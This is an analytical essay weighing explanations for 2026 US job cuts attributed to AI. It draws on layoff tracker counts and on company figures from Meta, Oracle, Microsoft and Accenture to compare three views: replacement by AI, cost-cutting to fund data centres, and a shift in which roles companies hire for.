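Cuts attributed to AI in 2026 totaled 112,713 by the end of July and 142,393 by the end of November. The November figure is about 21% of all cuts announced in 2026 and 160% more than the total for the same months of 2025. AI was still the leading reason for the year at the end of August, but it has probably lost that position since, because market and economic conditions led in each of the next three months. About 12,000 of the 87,000 cuts announced in September and October would have been enough to put those conditions ahead of AI for the year.

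Monthly changes in the AI total depend heavily on a few large announcements. Block's 4,000 cuts, for example, would make up most of February's AI total if they were counted in it. The changes can't measure what AI can do, because AI systems did not become less capable between May and October.

November is probably another example. Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company based in Ohio, announced that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) listed 15,790 cuts for Ohio that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and 16,807 for consumer products companies nationwide. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both totals. Challenger counts multi-year plans in full when the employer announces them. If it attributed this plan to AI, much of the November jump consists of jobs that may last until 2030.

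Even so, the November figures give the replacement view some support from outside technology, where employers had rarely cited AI as a reason for cuts. Up to July the firm had found only one AI-attributed cut in health care, of 39 jobs at a telehealth company. In November insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and HRD named Allstate as one that cited AI. Insurers employ many people to handle claims and documents, so AI could plausibly reduce headcount there.

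Some of the growth since 2025 comes from employers now naming AI openly as a reason for cuts. In the first half of that year, the firm recorded only 75 cuts under AI but about 20,000 under technological updates. Andy Challenger suspected at the time that some of those 20,000 were really due to AI. The "possibly AI" category had 20,219 cuts in all of 2025, but only 12, all at Montefiore, in the first eight months of 2026. If all 20,219 belong with the AI cuts of 2025, the rise to November 2026 is about 90% instead of 160%.

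### Why total US cuts fell

US employers announced 217,362 job cuts in the first quarter of 2026, 56% fewer than the 497,052 a year earlier, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026). One might expect total cuts to rise, not fall, if AI is replacing workers on a large scale.

Most of that fall is due to unusually large federal job cuts in early 2025, which the Trump administration made partly through its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges and publishes summaries of economic data, gave a first-quarter total of 217,607 for 2025 without government jobs. Subtracting the 2,270 government cuts from the first-quarter total for 2026 leaves 215,092, which is only about 1% lower.

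This answers the objection for the first quarter but not for the rest of the year.

| Period | Cuts outside government, 2025 | Cuts outside government, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 217,607 | 215,092 | −1% |
| January to April | 320,266 | 289,330 | −10% |
| January to August | 597,089 | 507,685 | −15% |
| January to November | 854,000 to 876,000 | 668,716 | −22% to −24% |

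The April figures come from another summary by CME Group (2026). The range for November 2025 is an estimate, because Blumenfeld gave the fall in government cuts only as a rounded 92%.

The gap widened during the year, even though AI-attributed cuts had more than doubled. Cuts for all other reasons must therefore have fallen sharply, by roughly a third outside government. AI may have added to layoffs in a year when employers had fewer other reasons to make them. Or some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have called restructuring or cost-cutting in 2025. The monthly count can't separate these explanations, because it records the reason an employer gives and not what would have happened without AI.

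Replacement should be easiest to see in the technology sector, since Andy Challenger and others say coding is the work AI does best. Tech cuts through August 2026 were 52% higher than in the same months of 2025, which fitted the claim that AI was replacing workers. By the end of November, the increase had shrunk to 16%. Tech companies announced about 23,300 cuts from September to November, fewer than half of the 51,300 in the same months of 2025, although AI models had become much better at the work. Some companies may have made their AI-related cuts early, as Dorsey did at Block. But if better AI led directly to more layoffs, tech cuts should have been rising that autumn.

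## The case that the cuts are mainly about cost

Meta gave cost as a reason when it announced in April 2026 that it would lay off about 10% of its staff. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, told employees in a memo that the cuts would make the company more efficient and "allow us to offset the other investments we're making". Fortune (2026) took "other investments" as a reference to Meta's spending on AI.

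People who think the cuts are mainly about cost believe that most large employers were in a similar position. They argue that three causes combined to produce the cuts. Technology companies hired too many people between 2020 and 2022, so they had staff they could manage without. Capital spending, mostly on data centres and chips, then began to use up their cash, and payroll was one of the few large expenses they could reduce within months. Investors were nervous about this spending and rewarded companies that limited their other spending.

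### Doing the work and taking the budget

AI matters in this explanation too, but as an expense. In the example of the imaginary support team of ten, an AI system reduced the work from 400 hours a week to 280, which was enough for seven people. Suppose instead that the company has no useful AI system and dismisses three people to help pay for a data centre. The other seven still have 400 hours of work, or about 57 hours each, so they have to work longer, answer customers more slowly or drop some tasks.

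Like Lee, TradingPlatforms counts both kinds of cut as AI-related. Its July list covered cuts linked to AI restructuring, automation or a strategic move towards AI, according to Compare the Cloud. Oracle and Meta accounted for 40% of the 90,065 cuts on the list. Meta was reportedly winding down its metaverse projects to fund AI infrastructure. If most of Oracle's cuts had a similar cause, a large part of the AI-linked total reflects the cost of AI rather than its ability to do people's work.

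### Meta

Meta cut more than 1,000 jobs in January in Reality Labs, its virtual-reality unit, and several hundred more in March, according to *Meta to Slash 10% Workforce, Cancel 6,000 Hires* (2026). The April memo announced the largest round, about 8,000 job cuts on 20 May. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the leaked memo was accurate. In its email to those who lost their jobs, Meta again said the cuts would help offset other investments, according to VCPost (2026).

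Meta's three rounds of cuts add up to roughly 9,500 jobs. Published counts run from about 9,700 to 10,400, probably because only approximate numbers exist for the two smaller rounds. The Next Web (2026) reached 14,000 by adding the 6,000 openings that Meta cancelled to the 8,000 layoffs. Meta's headcount was 75,472 at the end of June, only 1% lower than a year earlier, but that still included about 8,000 people affected by the May cuts (Meta, 2026). Without them it would have been about 67,500.

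The company's accounts show why it wanted to save money. Second-quarter revenue rose 28% to $60.8 billion, but costs rose 55%. Operations brought in $31.9 billion in cash, and capital spending used $31.1 billion of it. That left $784 million in free cash flow, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier.

However, Meta was not reducing its total pay bill. Share-based pay rose by $2.8 billion in the same quarter, from $4.8 billion to $7.7 billion. HR Dive, a trade news site, had reported in late 2025 that the company's pay costs were growing faster because of technical hires, particularly in AI. Even at $400,000 a year each, the 8,000 people laid off in May would have cost $3.2 billion a year, not much more than the rise in share-based pay in that single quarter.

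The savings were hard to see in Meta's next results. Third-quarter costs rose 68% and operating income fell 37% (Meta, 2026). Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributed the pressure on profit to AI spending and billions of dollars in legal settlements.

### Oracle

Oracle sells databases and business software and rents out computing power from its data centres. Demand for AI computing power has grown faster than Oracle can supply it. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, shows that capital spending rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion in the financial year that ended in May 2026. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash, so free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. Oracle issued $43 billion of bonds during the year.

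Analysts were discussing layoffs as a source of cash before the largest round took place. Capacity (2026) reported in early February that the investment bank TD Cowen estimated Oracle's contract with OpenAI could require $156 billion of capital spending. The bank thought that cutting up to 30,000 jobs could free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow, and that Oracle might also sell Cerner, the health-records company it bought in 2022. In March, Oracle dismissed thousands of people in several countries. According to Fortune (2026), Oracle already had a restructuring plan that it expected to cost up to $1.6 billion, mostly in severance, so it wasn't simply following the bank's suggestion.

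TD Cowen's estimate of the savings looks too high. BenefitsPRO (2026) gave the bank's full range as 20,000 to 30,000 jobs. If the low savings figure goes with the low job figure, and the high with the high, each job cut would save between $333,000 and $400,000 a year. Even at the lower rate, Oracle's 162,000 employees would have cost $54 billion a year, more than its total operating expenses of $46.8 billion.

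Oracle has attributed some of its job cuts to AI. In its March results, Oracle (2026) said AI code generation let it build "more software in less time with fewer people". In its annual report, filed in June, the company said that using AI across its operations had "resulted" in reductions to its workforce. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) called this the most candid admission yet that AI was replacing jobs at scale.

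That reading goes too far. The sentence appears in a list of risks and doesn't give the number of jobs lost to AI. The passage before it also attributes workforce adjustments to management changes, product changes, performance, strategy and acquisitions. Elsewhere in the report, Oracle said that most of the restructuring was meant to support its cloud products, and that spending on those products, including cloud infrastructure, had offset some of the savings.

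According to The Next Web, TD Cowen estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 of the cuts were at Oracle Health, the business built on Cerner, while Oracle largely spared its cloud infrastructure and AI teams. If AI coding tools were the main cause, the savings should appear first among developers. But Oracle's employee-related costs in research and development, including share-based pay, rose by $234 million over the year, while lower staff costs helped reduce sales and marketing expenses by $320 million. This is only moderate evidence, because the March layoffs came too late in the financial year to have much effect on that year's totals.

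The Next Web also mentioned a more direct example of replacement. Time reported that Oracle had given the work of 47 database administrators in Austin to automated systems supervised by three senior architects. The Next Web could not confirm this from Oracle's disclosures. If the report is true, AI replaced that team, but the case accounts for fewer than 50 of Oracle's cuts.

Counts of Oracle's cuts range from 21,000 to 30,000, and they measure different things. The lowest figure is the fall in Oracle's workforce over the financial year, after new hires. That figure includes more than 3,000 cuts that Eurofound, an EU agency, recorded in September 2025. A tracker for 2026 should leave those cuts out.

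TradingPlatforms listed 25,254 cuts at Oracle from January to August 2026. Its July list had 25,754, but its April figure was also 25,254, so one digit in the July figure is probably wrong. The 30,000 figure may never have been a count. It matches the top of TD Cowen's forecast of 20,000 to 30,000 cuts, and Oracle's executives neither confirmed nor denied layoffs on their March earnings call. After the cuts, Constellation Research gave the same range for the number of jobs Oracle had cut.

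### Microsoft

Microsoft's cuts are harder to add up because in 2026 it relied partly on voluntary departures. It had laid off about 6,000 people in May 2025 and 9,000 in July 2025. More than 40% of these cuts were in software engineering, according to HRD's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce* (2026). Research and development staff made up about 35% of Microsoft's workforce in June 2026, so engineers may have lost only slightly more than their share of jobs, and the 40% figure may not be strong evidence that AI was replacing programmers.

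In April 2026 Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to about 8,750 US employees, and about 2,625 accepted, according to a post quoted in *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue* (Tsai, 2026). GeekWire compared the programme's cost to one day of Microsoft's revenue, then about $900 million. The 4,800 layoffs already described followed in July.

On 26 October, Microsoft made a much larger offer. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft earnings preview* that the company had invited about 60,000 employees to apply for buyouts. Some news outlets misreported the offer as a layoff. Kitson (2026) wrote in *Microsoft’s cloud revenue beats expectations on strong Azure growth* that the company planned to cut 60,000 jobs. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) claimed in the headline of *微软刚宣布裁掉四分之一员工，利润爆表股价大涨* that Microsoft had cut a quarter of its staff, although the article correctly described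 the scheme as voluntary.

Microsoft expected only a fraction of the 60,000 to leave. If 30% accept the offer, as in the spring, 18,000 will leave, and a tracker that counted all 60,000 would overstate the departures more than threefold. However, the spring offer was a retirement programme, so its acceptance rate may be a poor guide to this one.

Microsoft's headcount fell from 228,000 to 223,000 in the year to June 2026, its first decline in a decade, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Revenue Rose 18% as Fiscal 2026 Workforce Fell by 5,000* (2026). The July 2025 layoffs and the spring retirements together total more than twice that decline, so Microsoft must have hired several thousand people over the same period, unless many of those leaving were still on the payroll in June.

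The evidence for a cost motive comes more from journalists than from Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company was controlling costs as AI took up more of its budget. It also reported that Microsoft expected to invest about $190 billion in 2026, 61% more than the previous year. Tsai quotes a Seattle Times report that the October buyouts were an attempt to control labour costs without layoffs. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had spoken in the spring only of "building high performing teams that operate with pace and agility".

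### How much the cuts save

A rough estimate shows how far these job cuts could pay for AI. It assumes that an average job costs $400,000 a year at Meta, $300,000 at Microsoft and $150,000 at Oracle, where nearly two-thirds of employees work outside the US. These guesses include benefits and shares. The estimate also assumes that nobody replaces the people who leave, and it ignores severance. For Microsoft, it counts the spring retirements and the July layoffs.

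| | Oracle | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut in 2026 | 25,254 | 10,400 | 7,425 |
| Assumed yearly cost per job | $150,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Yearly saving | $3.8 billion | $4.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Yearly capital spending | $55.7 billion | $137.5 billion | $190 billion |
| Saving as a share of capital spending | 7% | 3% | 1% |

Oracle's capital spending figure covers the financial year to May 2026. Meta's is the midpoint of its forecast for 2026, and Microsoft's is its forecast for the same year.

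Meta's severance bill suggests that the guess of $400,000 a year per employee, including shares and benefits, is plausible. The bill was $1.18 billion, or about $147,500 for each of the 8,000 people. Meta offered 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for each year of service, which is half a year's pay for someone who had been there five years. That implies base pay of up to $295,000 a year.

Layoffs on this scale can't pay for the data centres, and that conclusion doesn't depend much on the guesses. If every job cost twice as much as assumed, the savings would still be only 14% of capital spending at Oracle, 6% at Meta and 2% at Microsoft. Without that doubling, including the 6,000 openings that Meta cancelled would raise its share to about 5%. If 18,000 people accept Microsoft's October offer, its share will reach 4%.

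The cuts can still improve the figures that investors and lenders look at. Meta's free cash flow in the second quarter was only $784 million. A saving of $4.2 billion a year is about $1 billion a quarter. Even if half of that would have been paid in shares instead of cash, the other half would have increased that quarter's free cash flow by about two-thirds.

The payroll savings also have a larger effect on profit than the table suggests, because a company spreads the cost of a data centre over several years as depreciation, while most salaries reduce profit straight away. Meta's depreciation and amortization in the second quarter was $2 billion higher than a year earlier, or $8 billion a year at that rate. The estimated payroll saving would offset about half of that increase.

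Meta had a reason to protect its profits, because it had told investors that its operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025. After nine months it was about 7% lower. Oracle's estimated saving from job cuts is nearly four times the $1 billion rise in its yearly interest bill. Job cuts can therefore protect profits while spending on data centres rises, though it is too simple to say that companies are trading staff for data centres.

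### Over-hiring and the reply from growing companies

The pandemic hiring boom explains less of the 2026 cuts than it did of earlier ones. Meta's headcount grew by 6% in 2025, or about 4,500 people, to 78,865, according to Meta (2026). That growth is hard to explain if the company still had too many people left from its 2020 to 2022 hiring. Microsoft's research and development staff peaked in 2024, well after the boom.

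Oracle fits better, but its extra staff came mainly from its acquisition of Cerner. The deal added thousands of employees in 2022, and Oracle's workforce is now slightly smaller than it was beforehand, according to AskFuzz (2026), a news summary. Constellation Research also said Oracle might simply be returning to a suitable size after the deal.

Companies can also have too many people in some teams for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. Tsai quotes an anonymous former Microsoft employee who resigned in June and described the previous 18 months as "deeply unproductive", with constant reorganisations and very little to do. This is one person's account, but a company could cut a job like that without using AI to do the work.

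People who blame AI reply that the companies making these cuts are profitable and growing. Microsoft's revenue rose 18% in its last financial year and Oracle's rose 17%. A company with 10% too many staff whose work grows by 18% a year would need all of them after about seven months, so it could stop hiring and wait. Over-hiring alone is therefore a poor explanation for cutting a tenth of its staff three or four years after the boom.

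This reply is weak because it assumes that work grows as fast as sales. Most of Oracle's growth came from renting out computing power. Its cloud infrastructure revenue rose 77%, while software support revenue rose 1% and software licence revenue fell 9%. A new data centre can bring in a lot of money with few employees, so Oracle could have had too many people in its older businesses even as total sales grew quickly. Part of Meta's growth came from a 12% rise in the average price per advert, which doesn't necessarily require more staff.

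The reply is also much weaker against the explanation based on capital spending, which predicts cuts at growing companies, since a company can have excellent sales and still be short of cash. Oracle is building data centres because it has more orders than it can fill. In the quarter to August 2026, its revenue rose 30%, but its free cash flow was minus $5 billion and it sold $20 billion of new shares, according to Oracle (2026).

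### What share prices can show

Some share prices rose sharply after layoffs. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, gained 17% in after-hours trading after announcing 4,000 cuts, according to IANS's *Global Tech Layoffs Hit 1.63 Lakh in 2026* (2026). The software company ServiceNow gained about 9% over the week after its cuts. Stanislava Savisheva, an analyst at TradingPlatforms, said investors now saw mass layoffs as "a sign of discipline", provided the company presented them as a move towards AI.

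Cisco's 17% gain is too large for the job cuts to explain all of it. If each job cost $300,000 a year, cutting 4,000 of them would save $1.2 billion a year. Even if investors valued every dollar of yearly savings at $20, that would add $24 billion to the company's value. Cisco was worth more than $200 billion, so a 17% rise added more than $34 billion. Investors must have been reacting to other news as well. Large after-hours moves often follow quarterly results, which many companies publish after the market closes.

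ServiceNow's gain is also hard to attribute to its cuts, because they coincided with news that its AI products had passed $1 billion in annual contract value, and a week is long enough for the whole software sector to move. To isolate the effect of layoffs, a researcher would compare each company's share price with those of similar companies over the same days, leave out announcements that coincided with other important news, and include layoffs after which the price fell.

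Oracle cut more jobs than any other company on TradingPlatforms' list, but its shares fell in June after it disclosed the smaller workforce, according to RTTNews. Asianet Newsable reported that some investors were worried about Oracle's debt and its dependence on a few customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's shares fell 4.2% after its July results, the first since the May layoffs. Microsoft's shares rose almost 2.9% two days after the October buyout offer, but that was in response to strong results.

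Share prices can show that investors sometimes welcome a package of news that includes layoffs. That gives executives an incentive to cut jobs, especially if much of their pay is in shares. But share prices can't show why a particular company cut jobs, or whether AI is doing the work. Investors may buy because they think AI will replace the staff, or just because they expect a smaller wage bill.

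### The charge of AI washing

Companies have a reason to attribute job cuts to AI if investors prefer that explanation. Critics call it AI washing when a company presents a cut made for other reasons as a result of AI. Savisheva has come close to making this accusation, although her own firm publishes one of the most widely quoted counts of AI-linked layoffs. She said "many of this year's layoffs are the result of strategic business decisions" rather than AI directly replacing workers. She thinks many organisations are using the move to AI to speed up cost-cutting and remove layers of management. The economists who urged caution in The Irish Times made a milder version of the same point, and some managers have admitted in surveys to overstating AI's role.

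Oracle is more open than Meta or Microsoft to the charge of crediting AI for cuts made to save money. It said publicly that AI lets it manage with fewer people, and it had a commercial reason to say so because it sells AI services and software with AI built in. In the same passage of its March results, Oracle also claimed that AI code generation is making its applications more competitive and more profitable. The commercial motive doesn't make Oracle's statement about staffing false, but Constellation Research thought it remained to be seen whether AI had made the company more efficient or whether it just needed to cut costs any way it could.

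The charge doesn't fit Meta's April memo, in which Gale openly gave efficiency and the cost of other investments as the reasons. TradingPlatforms classed those cuts as AI-linked because the savings were going towards AI. A reader who sees only the total could easily conclude that AI had replaced 10,400 people at Meta, which the company did not claim in the memo.

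## The case that companies are changing which roles they hire for

The replacement view and the cost view both treat layoffs as a way to manage with fewer people. WION argued that AI is one of several causes of the cuts, and that the larger change is in which roles companies keep, drop and create. A spring article from the University of Sydney (2026) also listed several causes, including pandemic over-hiring, financial pressure and failed projects.

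NDTV reported a version of this argument about Indian IT companies from a commentator named Tulsian, who described the traditional company as a triangle, with thousands of junior employees doing routine work at the base and a few bosses at the top. If AI does the routine work, Tulsian argued, the company needs a different shape, not just a smaller triangle.

This explanation overlaps with the replacement view, because AI takes over junior work in both. But a company that is changing its roles should cut and recruit at the same time, and its job adverts should shift towards new kinds of work. Its total headcount may hardly change. A company that is replacing people with AI needs fewer employees for the same output and has no particular reason to recruit, while one that is saving money should limit hiring as well as cut jobs.

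### How a change of roles appears in the figures

Suppose a company with 10,000 employees cuts 1,000 support and junior roles, each costing an average of $60,000 a year. Over the same period it hires 600 engineers and data-centre staff at $150,000 a year each, and nobody else joins or leaves.

| Source | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Layoff tracker | 1,000 jobs cut |
| Headcount | Down 400, or 4%, to 9,600 |
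| Payroll | Up $30 million a year |
| A dismissed support worker | One job lost, and 600 vacancies that mostly need other skills |

Payroll is better evidence of a change in a company's mix of roles than the tracker or headcount, neither of which would show it. A company that only wanted to spend less on staff would not end up with a larger wage bill. Meta's share-based pay rose by $2.8 billion in the quarter of its largest layoffs, which is more consistent with a change in roles than with simple cost-cutting.

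Internal moves can make the announced number of cuts higher than the number of people dismissed. If the company trains 60 of the 1,000 for new roles before the layoffs take effect, it dismisses 940 people and recruits 540 from outside. Headcount still ends at 9,600, and a tracker that relies on the first announcement still records 1,000 cuts.

### Accenture

The closest real case is Accenture, a consulting and IT services company. In September 2025, its chief executive, Julie Sweet, set out a plan to "rotate our workforce", according to Accenture's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025). The plan was mainly to retrain staff, but Accenture was also quickly dismissing people where it thought retraining was "not a viable path for the skills we need", and looking for efficiencies, some through AI.

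Sweet told an analyst that these people were leaving "so we can get more of the skills in we need". Accenture had more than 779,000 employees and expected that number to grow over the next year in all three of its regions. Its AI and data staff had already risen from 40,000 to 77,000 in two years.

Accenture did go on to hire, and its headcount had risen to 784,000 a quarter later, according to SightsIn Plus, an HR news site. The site reported that mass hiring for older kinds of role had slowed while Accenture recruited specialists in generative AI and cloud security. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that Sweet was still talking about the need to "rotate our capabilities" a year after the original announcement.

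Press reports often put Accenture's 2025 cut at about 11,000 people it could not retrain, which would be about 1.4% of its workforce. Accenture told the HR news site People Matters that some employees would leave but that it still expected its overall headcount to rise.

Accenture also had financial motives. It expected the programme to cost about $865 million, including the sale of two businesses it had acquired, and to save more than $1 billion. The company said it would reinvest the savings in its business and staff and still slightly raise its profit margin. If it did so, most of the savings went to different people and projects.

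Accenture's consultants were spending about 93% of their available time on client projects, which an analyst on the call described as a record. Sweet attributed this to demand and said the dismissals were not really related to it. Some staff could still have had little to do, but such a high average makes general over-hiring an unlikely explanation for the dismissals.

Accenture sells companies help with AI and with retraining their staff, so it has a commercial reason to present its own layoffs as an orderly exchange of skills. The later rise in headcount is stronger evidence than anything Sweet said, because headcount would not have risen if the company were only cutting jobs.

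### Cuts and hiring at other companies

Few of the other companies fit this case as well. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 Microsoft was cutting jobs while Meta was offering lucrative pay packages to elite AI scientists. This shows demand moving between kinds of worker across the industry, but it doesn't show a single company changing which roles it hires for.

Meta's own cuts in 2026 are more useful evidence. In March it announced that it would close Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality platform, by June. Reality Labs, the division that developed the platform, had 15,000 employees in January, according to the University of Sydney article. When a company closes a product, much of the work on it is no longer needed, so no AI system has to take it over. Some of the Reality Labs cuts therefore look like a change in what Meta wants people to work on. They also saved money for AI, so they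 fit the view that companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI too.

Other companies have mainly removed managers. Fortune (2026) described the cuts at ASML and Amazon as trimming corporate bloat at growing companies, not as a direct result of automation. *Is 2026 shaping up to be another year of mass layoffs?* (2026) named "flattening", the removal of layers of management, among the causes of the year's cuts and argued that companies were redesigning how they operate. Removing a layer of managers changes the mix of roles but doesn't require the company to create new ones, so it is weak evidence for WION's argument unless hiring follows.

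Rediff's *AI Changes Who Gets Hired And Fired* (2026) reported that the average number of people laid off per tech company rose from about 221 in 2023 to nearly 517, although total tech layoffs fell in 2025. The average would rise if companies were reorganising whole departments, but it would also rise if fewer small firms were making cuts, which has nothing to do with roles.

Atlassian, an Australian software company, cut 10% of its staff in March 2026 and linked the decision to AI, according to the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI. What's really going on?* (2026). It reportedly spared employees with transferable skills, though this is unconfirmed. If it did, then like Accenture, it kept people it could move to other work.

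Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began hiring people for customer service again, after its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the AI system, so it was changing how people and AI shared the work. The case counts against the simplest version of the view that AI replaces workers, but it is also a reason for caution about WION's view. A role that a company drops one year may return the next, so someone who looks at only one of those years could mistake a failed experiment for a lasting change.

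### Whether headcount held steady

Accenture's workforce grew slightly after it announced its cuts, and Microsoft's shrank by only about 2% in its last financial year. Block, by contrast, cut about 40% of its staff. A company that replaced most of the roles it cut with different ones would not shrink that much.

Oracle is somewhere in between. IANS reported 25,254 cuts there, all counted by April. Together with Eurofound's figure for the previous September, that makes over 28,000 cuts in a financial year in which Oracle's workforce fell by about 21,000. If the counts are right, Oracle hired about 7,000 more people than left by choice, or some of those it dismissed were still on the payroll at the end of May. Oracle therefore replaced at most about a quarter of the people it cut, compared with 60% at the invented company.

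Some of the roles Oracle cut don't match the argument either. Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* (2026) reported a second round of layoffs, affecting as many as 3,000 employees in India, and said product engineering teams were among the worst hit. According to the argument, companies should be keeping engineers. Oracle may have wanted engineers for its data centres instead of its older software products, but job titles alone can't show that.

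Some people who expect roles to change also expect fewer roles. In an article about Indian advertising and media on the trade news site Storyboard18, industry commentator Rooj predicted that companies would replace junior-heavy roles with "fewer, more specialised positions" in areas such as automation and analytics. If that is the usual pattern, the same decision both changes the roles and shrinks the workforce.

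### Job advertisements and junior staff

Job adverts should show a change of roles earlier than headcount does, because companies advertise before they hire. JobsPikr's *The AI Layoffs 2026 Reality Check* used adverts from more than 70,000 online sources. Adverts for AI engineers rose by 654% between the first half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, while those for customer service representatives fell by 24.9% over 18 months. JobsPikr also found that demand for roles that help companies adopt AI was rising sharply at the same companies that were cutting jobs, as we would expect if WION's argument is right.

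The two percentages are hard to compare because they don't show how many adverts there were for each job to begin with. Suppose there were initially 1,000 adverts for AI engineers and 100,000 for customer service staff. A 654% rise would add 6,540 adverts, while a 24.9% fall would remove 24,900. The mix would have shifted strongly towards AI, but there would be about 18,000 fewer adverts in total. AI engineer was a fairly new job title in 2024, so some of the growth may also come from employers renaming software jobs.

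A company that plans to cut 100 support staff could advertise for ten engineers to build and maintain an AI system that answers customers' questions. This undermines JobsPikr's argument that companies would not hire so many AI engineers to manage a technology that was replacing people. JobsPikr also noted that customer service adverts were falling before companies widely blamed AI, but this doesn't rule AI out, because Klarna was already using it in customer service in early 2024. JobsPikr sells job-advert data, so a finding that company announcements are misleading is useful to its business.

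The share of employees aged 21 to 25 at large public tech companies fell from 15% in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025, according to data from the pay-software company Pave that Fortune reported. At large private tech companies, it fell from 9.3% to 6.8%.

A halt in hiring could explain a fall of this size without any layoffs. The two dates are 31 months apart, so roughly half of those aged 21 to 25 at the start would have turned 26 by the end. If a company kept all of its young employees but stopped recruiting new ones, their share would fall by about half. The public companies' figures are therefore evidence of a collapse in junior hiring, whether or not young people were more likely to lose their jobs. The private companies' share fell by only about a quarter, which suggests that they kept recruiting more young people than the public companies did.

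A freeze on junior hiring fits the idea that companies are moving away from a staffing triangle with many junior employees at its base, but it would also save money. Checking whether the same companies kept hiring experienced people would help distinguish the two explanations. If they stopped recruiting at every level, saving money is the simpler explanation.

Some evidence suggests that hiring in India is moving from one kind of worker to another. Business Today's *India adds 2.6 AI jobs for every role lost* (2026) described a report by the investment bank Nomura in which India gained 2.6 AI jobs for each role it lost to AI. India accounted for more of both the jobs gained and the roles lost than any other country.

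This is difficult to reconcile with headcounts at the largest Indian IT companies. TCS cut its headcount by more than 12,000 in the year to March 2026, according to NDTV, and the combined headcount of the four biggest companies was still falling in the following quarter. Unless Nomura counted existing jobs that now involve AI, the new AI jobs must be mostly at other employers. If they are, roles are changing across the economy rather than within each company, which is a weaker form of WION's argument. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) supports that version, reporting that job creation in India was moving from traditional IT towards sectors such as manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and renewable energy. It blamed the cuts in entry-level IT posts on both automation and post-pandemic over-hiring.

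### Who gets the new jobs

Critics of this explanation object that new roles rarely go to the people who lost the old ones. Even if the invented company filled every vacancy with workers it had dismissed, 400 of the 1,000 would have no new job there. If it filled one in ten that way, 940 would have to look elsewhere.

Employers seem to be making such moves harder. Business Today reported that companies in India were moving away from hiring people in large groups and then training them, and giving priority to candidates who already had specialised AI skills. This puts a support worker who could learn the new job in six months at a disadvantage against someone who already has the skills.

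By September 2025, Accenture had trained more than 550,000 employees, about 70% of its staff, in the fundamentals of generative AI, far more than it dismissed. But it counted only 77,000 employees as AI and data professionals, and it did not say how many of the 37,000 it had added to that group in two years were existing staff. Training in the fundamentals may help employees keep their jobs without qualifying them for the new AI and data roles.

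US employees who lost their jobs at Amazon in early 2026 had 90 days to find another role in the company, followed by severance pay if they found none, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Took My Job*. This helps people whose skills already match a vacancy, but 90 days is too short for most people to train for a different occupation. The workers in the article also included senior employees, whose pay and experience may be hard to match to another opening in the company.

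Many of the new jobs are also very different from office work. Business Today's *AI jobs boom is here* (2026) reported that US demand was growing for workers who build and operate AI infrastructure as well as for AI specialists. An electrician's apprenticeship in the US usually takes four or five years, and data centres are often far from tech companies' offices. A programmer laid off in Seattle could in principle retrain to wire data centres in rural Texas, but few programmers will be able to afford the training or the move. In India, The Week also pointed to the social stigma attached to manual and field jobs, although AI is less likely to replace them.

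A poor match between old and new roles doesn't refute WION's account of why companies cut jobs. We should expect one if the account is right, because companies would have less reason to dismiss workers who could easily do the new work. The mismatch is a stronger objection to the conclusion people sometimes draw from the account, that job creation will make up for the losses, because Nomura's 2.6 new jobs are little help to someone who can't get any of them.

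New graduates may be worse off than dismissed employees. A company can offer its own staff retraining, an internal transfer or severance pay, but it has no duty to help people it never hired. Business Today warned that the skills gap threatened "freshers", the Indian term for people looking for their first job. If companies now want applicants who already have the skills, and no longer offer the junior jobs in which people used to learn them, they will be causing some of the shortage of specialists themselves.

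## Whether a company's stated reason shows the cause

The counts of AI-attributed cuts depend on what companies and the press say. An executive explaining a layoff has to think about investors, the remaining staff and the public, who don't all want to hear the same reason.

### Reasons to overstate AI and reasons to play it down

The main reason to overstate AI's role in job cuts is to please investors. Crediting AI makes a company look efficient and forward-looking, whereas blaming weak demand means admitting financial trouble, as People Managing People, a site for HR managers, points out. Investors also want proof that AI spending is paying off, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026), and a smaller workforce can look like proof.

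Gartner said in *A CCO’s Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026) that less than 1% of layoffs in 2025 were directly tied to productivity gains from AI. Employers attributed about 5% of that year's announced US cuts to AI. If the two percentages cover similar layoffs, roughly four in five of the cuts attributed to AI were made for reasons other than productivity gains already achieved, such as paying for AI or expecting gains later.

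Companies also have reasons to play down AI's role. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 people in August 2026, reported by Axios, 61% of US adults thought AI would mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. Employees don't want to hear that their managers are thinking of replacing them, and Andy Challenger told Axios that a reputation for doing so can "taint a company".

Naming AI as the reason for job cuts may also become a legal risk. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) describes a proposed state law under which employers that eliminate jobs because of AI would have to give workers 90 days of continued employment, equivalent pay or retraining. Fines for wilful violations could reach $10,000 a day. The law would give employers a strong reason to call such cuts a restructuring when they plausibly could.

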